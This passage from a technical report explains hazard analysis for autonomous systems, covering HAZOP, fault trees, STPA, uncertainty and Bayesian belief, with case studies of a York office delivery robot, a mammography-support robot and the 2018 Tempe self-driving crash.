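# Finding hazards in autonomous systems with explicit models and data, and showing how uncertainty enters their decisions

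## Hazards, environment models and uncertainty: the basic ideas

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, inspection drones and insulin pumps that set their own dose, all of which can injure people. Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways a machine could do harm, preferably before it is built. For autonomous systems, it requires an explicit model of the environment the machine will encounter, data on what happens once the machine is in use, and an account of how uncertainty about the environment affects its decisions.

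*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites London's Docklands Light Railway as an example of a system that has long run without drivers. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, so the trains encounter few surprises, whereas a car on a city street encounters them all day.

### What changes when a machine decides

A person driving from York to London works out the details on the way and knows without being told that a cyclist looking over her shoulder is probably about to turn. The designers of an autonomous car must either specify such details in advance or leave them to software that learned from examples, in which case nobody has stated the objective explicitly. McDermid and colleagues think the most fundamental difficulty is that the machine takes over decisions from people without having their understanding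 of the world. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) add a practical consequence in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The safety of conventional machines often depends on a human operator who copes with unforeseen events. Without the operator, the analyst has to examine the environment much more systematically.

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors measure a quantity such as air pressure, and software uses it to derive a more abstract one, such as altitude, correcting for temperature and weather. The measured and derived quantities together make up the system's world model. The system then decides on a course of action and carries it out. Because the action changes the surroundings, or the system's place in them, the next round of sensing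 starts from a new situation.

Understanding a situation and deciding what to do are separate steps that are easy to confuse. For a car about to enter a roundabout, registering a cyclist is understanding, while choosing whether to enter or wait is deciding. A decision point is a moment at which the system must choose among listed options. The car can go wrong at either step. It may enter because its software missed the cyclist, or it may register the cyclist correctly and still enter.

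The real state is how the environment actually is when the system makes its decision. The belief is the system's stored estimate of that state, which the software acts on. It is either a plain yes or no or a probability for each possible state. Hawkins and colleagues set out the real state, belief and available options in a table to find the dangerous combinations.

A system's belief can be wrong even when no component has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents of this kind. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground, which it detected with sensitive sensors in its legs. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in those sensors. This was normal behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it, and in the handbook's account the software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines while the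 craft was still 40 metres up. The opposite error occurred in Moscow in 2012, when a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. Because the switches still indicated flight, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, stayed locked. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed and called for high engine power. The aircraft accelerated forward and eventually hit a highway embankment. The handbook attributes both accidents to the design of the whole system, not to a component failure.

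### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the natural environment. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its environment. Leveson and Thomas use a stricter definition, in which a hazard *will* lead to a loss under the worst conditions. They count as a loss anything that the people concerned find unacceptable, including a failed mission or a damaged reputation. In one of their examples, a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind, which the plant's engineers cannot control, and on how close the nearest town is, which they may not be able to control either.

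In this report, a car crossing an icy bridge too fast to keep its grip is a hazard, and the ice is a condition of the environment. This usage is narrower than the everyday one, in which the icy bridge itself is a hazard, and has the advantage of defining the hazard as something a designer can address.

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Salting an icy bridge makes a crash less likely, while a seat belt makes the outcome of a crash less severe without changing how likely the crash is.

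### Writing the environment down

An environment model is an explicit description of what the system may meet. It can be a simple list of objects and conditions, or it can also give probabilities for each of them and for how they change. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places and conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as motorways in daylight below a certain speed. The term comes from road vehicles. Hawkins and colleagues call the general form, which also covers robots and medical devices, the operational domain model (ODM). Once a system leaves that domain, the evidence for its safety no longer applies.

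Deciding how much detail to include in a model is hard. A model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area could list "people", but Hawkins and colleagues would list adults and children separately, because the difference affects how safely the bus can operate around them. However, adding detail quickly increases the number of combinations. Ten features with four possible values each already give more than a million, far more than any team can examine one by one.

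Designers also leave things out because they never thought of them. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington State whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move this way, so the device disabled them. They could not leave the ships, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as its makers intended, but they had apparently not considered ferries.

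Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for an open environment such as a city street, so the analysis will miss some dangerous situations inside the ODD. One of their remedies is to compare the list with operational data, which are records from real use such as sensor logs, encounters, incidents, complaints and crash reports. These records can reveal situations missing from the model and supply the frequencies required for a probability model. However, although a log of detections includes false alarms, an object that the sensors missed leaves no entry unless a collision, a complaint or a second sensor reveals it.

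*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with 30 participants, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved issue. One of the challenges it names is modelling an unpredictable physical environment.

### Three methods for finding hazards

Engineers who look for hazards in autonomous systems mostly start from methods developed for other machines. The example of the car at the roundabout shows how three of these methods work.

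HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, began in the chemical industry, where analysts applied it to flows of material through a plant. The analyst pairs each step or function of a system with each word on a short list of guide words and works out what the pair would mean. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins gives guide words for driving; those for perception include "no", "non-existent" and "too small". For the function "detect a cyclist", "no" could mean that the car misses a cyclist, and "non-existent" that it detects one who is not there. The procedure is mechanical and thorough. In one analysis of a lane-centring system, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, engineers paired seven guide words with 24 functions and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. But the analyst still has to interpret each word and think of the scene in which the deviation would hurt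 someone, and the guide words don't include details such as low sun or a cyclist hidden behind a van. Hawkins finds little guidance on either task for autonomous driving.

The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* describes a fault tree as a method in which the analyst specifies an undesired state, the top event, and then looks for all realistic ways it can come about, drawn as combinations of faults. For the top event "car hits cyclist", one branch might be "camera misses cyclist AND radar misses cyclist". Given a probability for each basic fault, the analyst can calculate the probability of the top event. If each sensor misses one cyclist in a hundred, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same cyclist one time in ten thousand. NASA published the handbook in 2002. An early calculation of this kind had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success,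 which discouraged the agency from doing any more quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

The roundabout calculation is weakest where it assumes that the sensors fail independently. Heavy spray might degrade both at once, and the tree includes that possibility only if the analyst thought of it. Leveson and Thomas also object that the arithmetic treats faults as random events. This is reasonable for a valve that wears out, but software does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs, so it is unclear what a failure probability for it would mean.

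Their own method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), treats safety as a control problem. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed; gives it when it is dangerous; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, the command "drive into the roundabout" is unsafe if it sends the car in front of a cyclist, or if it stops too soon and leaves the car standing across a lane.

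The analyst then has to explain how each unsafe command could arise, including from the controller's beliefs. A controller has what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, and a wrong picture can lead to an unsafe command even if every component works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft controller that disables the thruster while the craft is in the air because, in its process model, the craft has already landed.

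Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They advocate the method, so their claim deserves some caution. Hawkins does report that STPA produced over 1,000 causal factors for the lane-centring system, but a causal factor is not the same unit as a HAZOP malfunction, and a longer list is not automatically better. Leveson and Thomas also call the four categories provably complete. Even if they are, the analyst must still work out when a command becomes dangerous. Hawkins considers the last step, the search for causes, the hardest. It relies heavily on the engineer's knowledge and experience, and he knows of no systematic way to do it.

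### Two kinds of uncertainty

Possibilities the analyst overlooks are one of several sources of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, starts from a traditional division of uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world that more knowledge would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, including a wrong or incomplete model.

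Suppose the car reaches the roundabout in heavy rain. Whether a cyclist is coming round at that moment varies from one arrival to the next, and no study of the junction will settle it in advance, so this uncertainty is aleatory. The engineers may also not know how often the car's camera misses a cyclist in such rain, perhaps because they tested mostly on dry days. This uncertainty is epistemic, because they could find out. A month of test drives in the rain would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but leave the aleatory uncertainty unchanged. Khan and colleagues likewise treat the variability of weather as aleatory, and poor modelling or insufficient testing of it as epistemic. They also stress that uncertainty propagates. An error in the estimate of the current state passes into the prediction of future states, then into the decision, and finally into the movement of the machine.

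Hazard analysis is itself subject to epistemic uncertainty. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes a hypothetical safety meeting before a flight trial. The project managers know that the operating limits of one piece of equipment are missing from the documents, but they have never followed this up. A junior engineer wonders whether the pilot will have too much to do, but keeps quiet because she is unsure whether this counts as a safety matter. The missing limits are a known uncertainty that nobody tracked, while the pilot's workload is an unknown uncertainty to everyone except the junior engineer. Leong and colleagues find that existing methods tend to ignore unknown uncertainties, and they offer a checklist of causes, drawn from the literature on more than 30 safety topics, to help identify some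 of them. They warn against relying on the checklist too heavily because it may not be complete.

### Updating a belief

When a system represents its belief as a probability, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each new observation should change it. Suppose a cyclist is present on one arrival in ten, so the belief before any observation is 0.1. The detector finds 90% of the cyclists who are present and raises a false alarm on 5% of the arrivals with no cyclist.

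Over 1,000 arrivals, a cyclist is present 100 times, and the detector reports 90 of them and misses 10. On the other 900 arrivals the road is clear, and the detector raises 45 false alarms and stays silent 855 times. It therefore reports a cyclist 135 times in all, and on 90 of those occasions there is one:

P(cyclist | detection) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

It is silent 865 times, and on 10 of those occasions it has missed someone:

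P(cyclist | no detection) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 0.012

A single alarm raises the belief that a cyclist is present to two thirds, which is lower than people often expect from a detector that finds 90% of cyclists. Clear roads are so much more common than cyclists that even a small rate of false alarms produces many of them. The starting figure of 0.1 comes from the environment model, and the result depends heavily on it. On a road where only one arrival in a hundred meets a cyclist, an alarm from the same detector should raise the belief to about 0.15.

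The other two numbers can also be wrong. If heavy rain cuts the detection rate from 90% to 60% and the false alarm rate stays the same, silence should leave the belief at about 0.045, nearly four times the dry-weather value. Software that uses the dry-weather rate will still report 0.012, with no indication of the epistemic uncertainty behind that figure.

Engineers can look for such errors by checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They collect the cases where the system reported a probability near 0.67 and count how often a cyclist was there. If the fraction is about two thirds, the system is well calibrated at that level. If the car has moved to the quieter road and its software still assumes one cyclist in ten arrivals, the fraction will be nearer 15%. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a device that always reported 0.1,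 whatever was on the road, would be perfectly calibrated at the first roundabout but useless. Good agreement over a whole year can also hide overconfidence at night if underconfidence by day cancels it out.

### From belief to action

A belief of 0.67 does not by itself determine what the car should do, because the two possible errors differ in severity. Hawkins and colleagues show this with their own roundabout example. Stopping for a cyclist who is not there may cause a rear-end collision, but that is less severe than hitting a real one.

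Let H be the cost of driving into an object and W the cost of waiting for nothing, and let the correct choices cost nothing. With belief *p*, entering has an expected cost of *p* × H and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × W. Waiting is the better choice when *p* is greater than W / (W + H). With W set at 1 and three invented values for H, the same two beliefs lead to three different policies:

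| Cost of hitting the object (H) | Wait if belief exceeds | After a detection (0.67) | After no detection (0.012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | wait | wait |
| 10 | 0.091 | wait | enter |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | enter | enter |

The last row might describe a plastic bag drifting across the road with a lorry close behind. The first row is closer to the cyclist case, where the car should wait even when its detector reports nothing, because a 1.2% chance that a cyclist is there is still too high. A car that decided after a single scan would therefore never enter the roundabout, but it can scan again. If errors in successive scans are independent, a second scan that detects nothing lowers the probability to about 0.12%, and the car can go. If the cyclist is hidden behind a van, however, both scans will miss her for the same reason, and the second adds almost no information. Engineers use decision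 processes with hidden states for choices that extend over many steps, with a new observation at each.

Somebody has to set the value of H by deciding how many needless stops to accept to avoid one injury, because no detector can supply it. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists but leave it outside their guidance, because it depends on ethics, law and which risks people will tolerate.

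### Four questions for any case

To understand how engineers dealt with these problems in a particular robot, aircraft or car, a reader can ask four questions. What did they model, and in how much detail? What data did they use, and did it come from real operation, tests or simulation? Where did uncertainty enter the decision: in sensing, belief, the prediction of what others would do, or costs? And what did they specify and check? The last answer may be an interaction rule, which is a checkable statement of how the system must behave towards another agent, together with its assumptions about that agent. It may also be a whole safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

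## An office delivery robot: finding hazards from a table of decisions

In 2022 a group at the University of York was developing small robots to carry parcels around a university building. The building has three floors of offices, laboratories and meeting rooms, with a large goods lift in the middle. Anyone inside can call a robot, load a parcel and send it to a colleague. A central server assigns the jobs, and the building management system opens doors and runs the lift. But each robot controls its own movement in corridors it shares with people.

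Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) tried out a method they call Decision Safety Analysis on these robots in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*. The method starts by identifying the points where the robot has to choose and working out which choices could hurt someone. It then applies HAZOP's guide words only to the steps that lead to those choices, whereas HAZOP applies them to every step of a task.

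### From the building to the decision

In the first of the method's five steps, the analysts use the domain model to list the environment variables, which are the features of the surroundings that bear on a decision. Osborne and colleagues divided a delivery into four tasks: requesting the robot, loading the parcel, travelling and unloading. Travelling has six exceptions: a moving object in the way, a static object in the way, a forbidden zone on the route, a doorway, a need to use the lift, and a blind corner, which is any corner the robot's sensors cannot see around. A blind corner may be permanent, such as one formed by a wall, or temporary, such as one created by a bag left against the side of a desk.

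The analysis includes only variables that could influence the decision. For a shuttle about to enter a roundabout, it would include a cyclist coming from the right but not a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind.

In the second step, the analysts identify the decision points and list the options at each. The options can only involve what the robot controls, which for a parcel robot is its speed and direction. At the blind corner, the robot can continue on its current path at the current speed, continue at a reduced speed, take another route, or stop and wait.

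The analysts then draw the task as an activity diagram, a kind of flowchart. It has separate symbols for decision points and for understanding points, where the software needs a fact such as whether there is a blind corner ahead. An earlier version of HAZOP for robots used other kinds of diagram, but Osborne and colleagues found that these did not make the decisions explicit.

### Sixteen combinations at a blind corner

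The third step combines each option with the real state and the robot's belief. The corner is there or it isn't, the robot registers a corner or it doesn't, and there are four options, so there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. In the fourth step the analysts judge how each one would end. Rearranged as a grid, the results look like this:

| Option | Corner, and the robot registers it | Corner, but the robot misses it | No corner, but the robot registers one | No corner, and the robot registers none |
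|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous | Safe, but rests on a software error | Correct |
| Continue at reduced speed | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but rests on a software error | Safe, but rests on a software error |
| Take another route | Correct | Safe, but rests on a wrong belief | Safe, but rests on a software error | Not listed |
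| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | Not listed |

The published extract has 14 rows and leaves out the last two combinations. Going by the neighbouring cells, the detour would be a harmless error and the stop would be as dangerous as any other sudden stop.

The third column holds the false positives, in which the robot registers a corner that does not exist. Osborne and colleagues mistakenly call these false negatives in their description of the step, but the false negatives are in the second column. The distinction matters because the two errors need different fixes, and adjusting a detector to reduce one usually increases the other.

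As with the car at the roundabout, the robot can hold a correct belief and still make an unsafe decision, which is why two cells in the first column are hazardous. Some other cells are safe only by accident. For example, a robot that registers a non-existent corner and then ignores it has made two errors that cancel out. The analysts still attach a requirement to that cell, which is sensible because either error could occur alone.

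The grid leaves out some combinations because the published table combines two facts. Its heading lists both a blind corner and a static object in the robot's path, but the table has only one true-or-false value for the pair. This is why the outcome in the first cell is "collision", since there is an object round the corner to hit. Varying the two facts separately would give four real states, four beliefs and four options, or 64 combinations. In general, *n* yes-or-no facts and *k* options give 4ⁿ × *k* combinations. Treating all six travel exceptions as yes-or-no facts at one decision point with four options would give 16,384, so a great deal depends on which variables the analysts judge relevant in the first step.

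### Two requirements from the table

The fifth step is to find mitigations for the dangerous cells. When the robot detects the corner but drives on, its software already has the information it needs, so the mitigation is a rule about the decision: the robot shall slow to 0.25 metres per second when it approaches a blind corner.

This rule selects an option that the analysts still rate as hazardous. Slowing down makes a collision less severe but does not rule one out, so a further requirement adds audible and visual alerts, and another requires the robot to account for blind corners when it plans its route. Osborne and colleagues give no calculation for the 0.25 figure. They say that setting such limits is difficult and needs more work, because the right limit depends on the robot's size, speed and brakes.

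The calculation would probably start with the stopping distance. A robot moving at speed *v*, which takes a time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a*, travels

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

before it stops. Take invented values of half a second for the reaction and 1 metre per second squared for the braking. From 1 metre per second, the robot needs a full metre to stop. From 0.25 metres per second it needs about 16 centimetres, and it carries a sixteenth of the energy. Against a box on the floor, that is a large improvement. It helps less against a person who comes round the corner at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, because the slow robot still takes three quarters of a second to stop, and in that time the person covers about a metre. Hence the need for the alerts.

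The second requirement covers the case where the robot fails to detect a blind corner. A speed rule in the robot's software would not help, because nothing would trigger it. Osborne and colleagues therefore require the building management system to enforce the lower speed in areas with blind corners. This covers permanent corners but not temporary ones, such as the one created by the bag against the desk. For those, they add a requirement that the robot be aware of blind corners on its path. They suggest a depth camera, which could detect that the robot cannot see as far as it normally does at that spot.

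The last requirement is that the robot must not register corners that do not exist. No real detector could fully satisfy either of the last two requirements. Engineers could test a version that set an acceptable rate for missed corners and another for false alarms.

### What the comparison with a full HAZOP supports

After using the table to separate dangerous decisions from harmless ones, the analysts apply HAZOP guide words only to the understanding points that feed the dangerous ones. For the whole robot, the method produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and 3 for the building management system. Osborne and colleagues then carried out a full HAZOP of every point in the diagrams for comparison. It ran to 834 lines, took a great deal of time, and added no requirement for the robots.

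The result is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of robot in one building, and the method's designers made the comparison themselves. They do not claim that the result generalises. They describe the building as a controllable environment, and were planning to apply the method outdoors, to several robots at once, and to robots that work with people. The paper does not report how many hours either analysis took, so we cannot tell how much effort the shorter one saved.

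Both analyses also started from the same diagrams and domain model. Both would miss anything important that the model omitted, such as a trolley with a low shelf, so their agreement would not show that the model was complete. Osborne and colleagues call a complete domain model essential to the method. They did not use records of real deliveries, which might have revealed gaps in the model.

The shortcut carries a further risk because analysts leave any outcome they mark as safe out of the later analysis. In the blind-corner table, stopping and waiting is "safe but inefficient". The 2022 paper's three authors also contributed to the SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, where a similar table for a robot with an object in its path lists the same option as a possible obstruction hazard. A robot parked in a corridor could block people in a hurry to leave. One entry in the outcome column therefore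 determines whether the analysts examine stopping any further.

### Why belief is a cause and not part of the scenario

The analysis produces a list of hazardous scenarios. Each combines what the system is doing, the relevant state of the environment, and the system's decision. In one scenario for the parcel robot, the robot is travelling to its destination, is approaching a blind corner with a static object in its path, and decides to continue at its current speed.

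The table has a column for the robot's belief, but this definition does not include it. Hawkins and colleagues state this rule explicitly and describe belief states as "merely hypothesised causes of a failure". The table lists a blind corner at full speed twice, once where the robot registered the corner and once where it missed it. In their scheme, these two entries are one hazardous scenario with two possible causes.

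Their insulin pump example shows why the definition cannot require a wrong belief. The patient's blood sugar rises and the pump's belief about it is correct, but the pump keeps the infusion rate unchanged, which can harm the patient.

There are also practical reasons to leave what the robot registered out of the scenario. Given the corner, the object and the speed, the collision will happen regardless of what the software has stored. An observer can check whether the robot slowed down with a tape measure and a stopwatch, but would need its logs to check what it registered. And if a team wrote the scenario as "the robot misses the corner and drives on", better detection would seem to solve the problem, even though the robot could still register a corner and fail to slow down.

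The analysts must still keep the belief column, however, because they learned from it that one cause needed a speed rule in the robot and the other needed a limit enforced by the building. Hawkins and colleagues keep this information in a separate report on the decision analysis.

### Building the table into a safety case

SACE first appeared in July 2022. The changes in version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, mostly concern verification. SACE's safety case starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and divides this into a claim about operation inside the domain and a claim about what happens outside it.

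Inside the domain, the developers have to show that they have found the hazardous scenarios and dealt with each one. The decision analysis is evidence that they have found them. It supports the claims that the analysts examined the decisions correctly and that they considered the robot's interactions with its environment, so a poor analysis undermines both. As an extra check, Hawkins and colleagues suggest a review by an independent expert or simulations of other situations and outcomes.

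#### How much detail the model needs

The table can only contain what is in the domain model. For an office robot, "door" is too coarse an entry, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may fail to detect a translucent door. Hawkins and colleagues would therefore record what doors and walls are made of. They also distinguish children from adults, which affects the outcome column because a collision that might bruise an adult could break a small child's bones. A wet floor could make either injury worse by causing the wheels to slip.

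The opposite mistake is to include too much detail. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins decided against classifying every conceivable object in advance, down to people's clothing and headgear, because most of that detail would not affect safety. For the York robot, they began with little more than rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors, and added detail only when a safety analysis showed it was needed.

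The first round of analysis suggested that the available sensors might have difficulty detecting some static objects. The team tested the sensors in a laboratory on a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container, under various kinds of lighting and in darkness. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions. Osborne and Hawkins concluded that the robot needed at least its lidar and its point cloud, a set of measured positions on nearby surfaces, to operate in the dark.

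Starting with a small model saves work, but someone still has to recognise the chair as a possible hazard. An analyst whose model lists only "furniture" has no particular reason to think about castors, and the team found the problem because they looked for objects that are hard to sense. Osborne and Hawkins had tried the approach only on this robot and say they need to apply it further before they can be confident in it.

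#### Scenarios that nobody listed

Any list of dangerous situations will miss some, so Hawkins and colleagues also want the design to cope with events that nobody anticipated. This usually means using redundant components of different types, because two identical cameras will fail on the same input. For example, they suggest giving a robot whose detector can miss translucent walls a second sensor of another type. They add that real diversity is especially hard to achieve in software.

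They also recommend runtime monitors, which are independent components that check the system's behaviour against fixed limits while it operates. A monitor that enforces a top speed near people would work even if the robot sped up for a reason that no analysis had identified. But engineers choose the limits, and SACE tells them to use the hazardous scenarios they have already identified. A monitor can therefore catch an unexpected cause of a known danger more easily than a danger nobody thought of.

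#### The safe operating concept

The requirements from the decision analysis go into what Hawkins and colleagues call the safe operating concept. It contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", the safety requirements for the whole system and, where necessary, one or more reduced domains. The requirements should describe behaviour visible from outside the system. The limit of 0.25 metres per second does this, but the requirement to be aware of blind corners concerns a component inside the robot, so it would belong at a lower level of the design.

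A reduced domain is a tighter set of limits that applies when something has gone wrong. For example, a passenger shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors may continue to a safe place at low speed. Osborne and Hawkins worked out such a case for the parcel robot. At 11 lux or less, which is far darker than a lit office, the robot is effectively blind if the lighting in front of it and its infrared camera both fail. It therefore has to monitor the light level and the condition of the camera and lights. It also has to check that it has slowed down after being commanded to.

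Near the threshold, passing clouds could make the robot switch repeatedly between normal and reduced operation. The usual solution is to set the threshold for returning to normal somewhat higher than the one for leaving it.

#### Outside the domain

Sometimes a system leaves its domain. An agricultural robot may be able to work in rain but not in snow, and rain can turn to sleet and then to snow without a clear boundary. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that the system will recognise the boundary, and they advise leaving a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour, with gusts of 20, might use a simple wind limit of 12 kilometres per hour. Some systems have to rely on indirect measurements, as when a car estimates rain intensity from the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers.

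The developers then need a strategy for minimising risk outside the domain. Some systems can return to it themselves; for example, a submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again. But a car has no control over a flash flood. Handing over to a person is often a poor choice, because a driver may need around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering, according to findings cited by Hawkins and colleagues. Osborne and Hawkins suggest that the parcel robot stop where it causes the least obstruction.

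The guidance covers work done before a system enters service. It does not explicitly deal with groups of collaborating machines, which leaves a gap for a building where one server coordinates several robots.

### When the dangerous decision is a person's

The blind-corner table models only one decision-maker, the robot. Other robots work so closely with people that much of the danger comes from what the people do. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, studied one such robot, also at York. Mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, requires the patient to hold an awkward position. Some people with reduced upper-body strength cannot hold it, and the radiographer cannot support them because of the radiation. MammoBot, a research prototype, supports the patient with two robotic arms. Thermal sensors estimate the patient's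 posture, and force sensors in the arms' wrists help keep the pressure gentle.

The team worked out the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with limited mobility, and drew it as an activity diagram with eight main stages. They then applied SHARD to the whole diagram. SHARD is a relative of HAZOP with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Decision Safety Analysis is meant to avoid this kind of exhaustive analysis. For human actions, the team used STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands and their causes, and separated radiographers' errors from patients' errors.

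A radiographer might approve a movement without checking the safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before confirming that the patient's posture is stable. A patient might misunderstand an instruction, fail to say that something hurts, or move away before the arms have returned to their rest position. Patients meet the robot only once every three years, so they have little chance to get used to it. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many of the hazards arose even when every component worked as it should. These hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread indications of what the system was doing.

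The blind-corner table would not capture these cases well. Taking the X-ray is the right option, and the robot's belief about the posture may be correct a second later, but the radiographer presses the button too soon. The table has no entry for time or for what the radiographer believes about the robot. Adding both would require many more rows.

Because of the analyses, the team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. One new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time. Another requires a waiting period after every change of posture. Both reduce the number of situations where safety depends on someone's timing.

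Stefanakos and colleagues based all this on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement. They did not observe a robot in clinical use, and their severity ratings are qualitative. Their study shows that people's actions can be the main source of hazards with an assistive robot. But they did not try Decision Safety Analysis on the same robot, so the study cannot show how many of those hazards that method would have missed.

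### A yes or a no leaves no room for doubt

The main limit of Decision Safety Analysis is that the belief in its published tables is either true or false. SACE builds in this limit by having analysts phrase every understanding point as a yes-or-no question. Sensor data often supports only an intermediate probability. For example, when a depth camera has a shorter range than usual, the probability that a bag is blocking its view might be 0.3.

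Before such a robot can use the speed rule, its software has to convert the probability of 0.3 into a yes or no. Suppose one robot registers a corner when the probability exceeds 0.5 and another when it exceeds 0.05. With the same camera and the same bag, the first robot drives on at full speed and the second slows down. The threshold determines how often each robot ends up in the dangerous cells, but the analysis doesn't include it, so the two robots' tables would be identical.

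A modest repair would be to add a third value, "unsure", to the belief. The blind-corner table would grow from 16 to 24 combinations, and the analysts would have to specify what the robot does when it is unsure. Two of the mammography team's revised requirements take a similar approach. One blocks arm adjustments when confidence in the patient's posture is low, and the other adapts the speed and force limits to the uncertainty of the estimate. Stefanakos and colleagues do not give a threshold for low confidence. To set one, engineers would have to keep the probability and weigh it against the consequences of the two errors, as designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems do.

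## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: crashes in which a car acted on a wrong belief

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software and put a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, and no sensor reported a fault.

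In the terms of the York robot's table, the real state was a person crossing the road, and the car's belief was something else. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
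| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; suppresses braking |
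| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert; plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The car did lose a little speed before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### How the software lost her track

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions. Each class except "other" had a typical goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software treated objects in the class "other" as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, leaving only one, which is not enough to calculate a speed.

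By 3.9 seconds before the impact, the sensors had been following Herzberg's sideways movement for 1.7 seconds. But the software had already reclassified her twice, which erased most of that history, and it predicted that she would travel along the next lane as a car would. Each later reclassification erased her track again.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Doing so would have helped it predict her path, though less than it should have, because Uber had not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the possible goals for pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains that the software could still predict a path from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian.

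### Doubt that did not reach the brakes

The software labeled the object a vehicle, then unknown, then a vehicle again, then a bicycle. These changes were a sign of epistemic uncertainty, because the software could not identify the object. An engineer watching the labels change would have concluded that the car should slow down until it was clearer what the object was. The NTSB's description of the software includes no step that does this. The planner received each new label and path without any history of the earlier ones, and none of those paths entered the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

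A planner could instead ignore the label, keep the track and slow down for anything whose movement might bring it into the car's path. The NTSB's measurements allow a rough test of this idea. At 3.9 seconds, Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's, which was 4.1 metres wide. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would be in the car's lane about three seconds later. The car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it would arrive in a little under four. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

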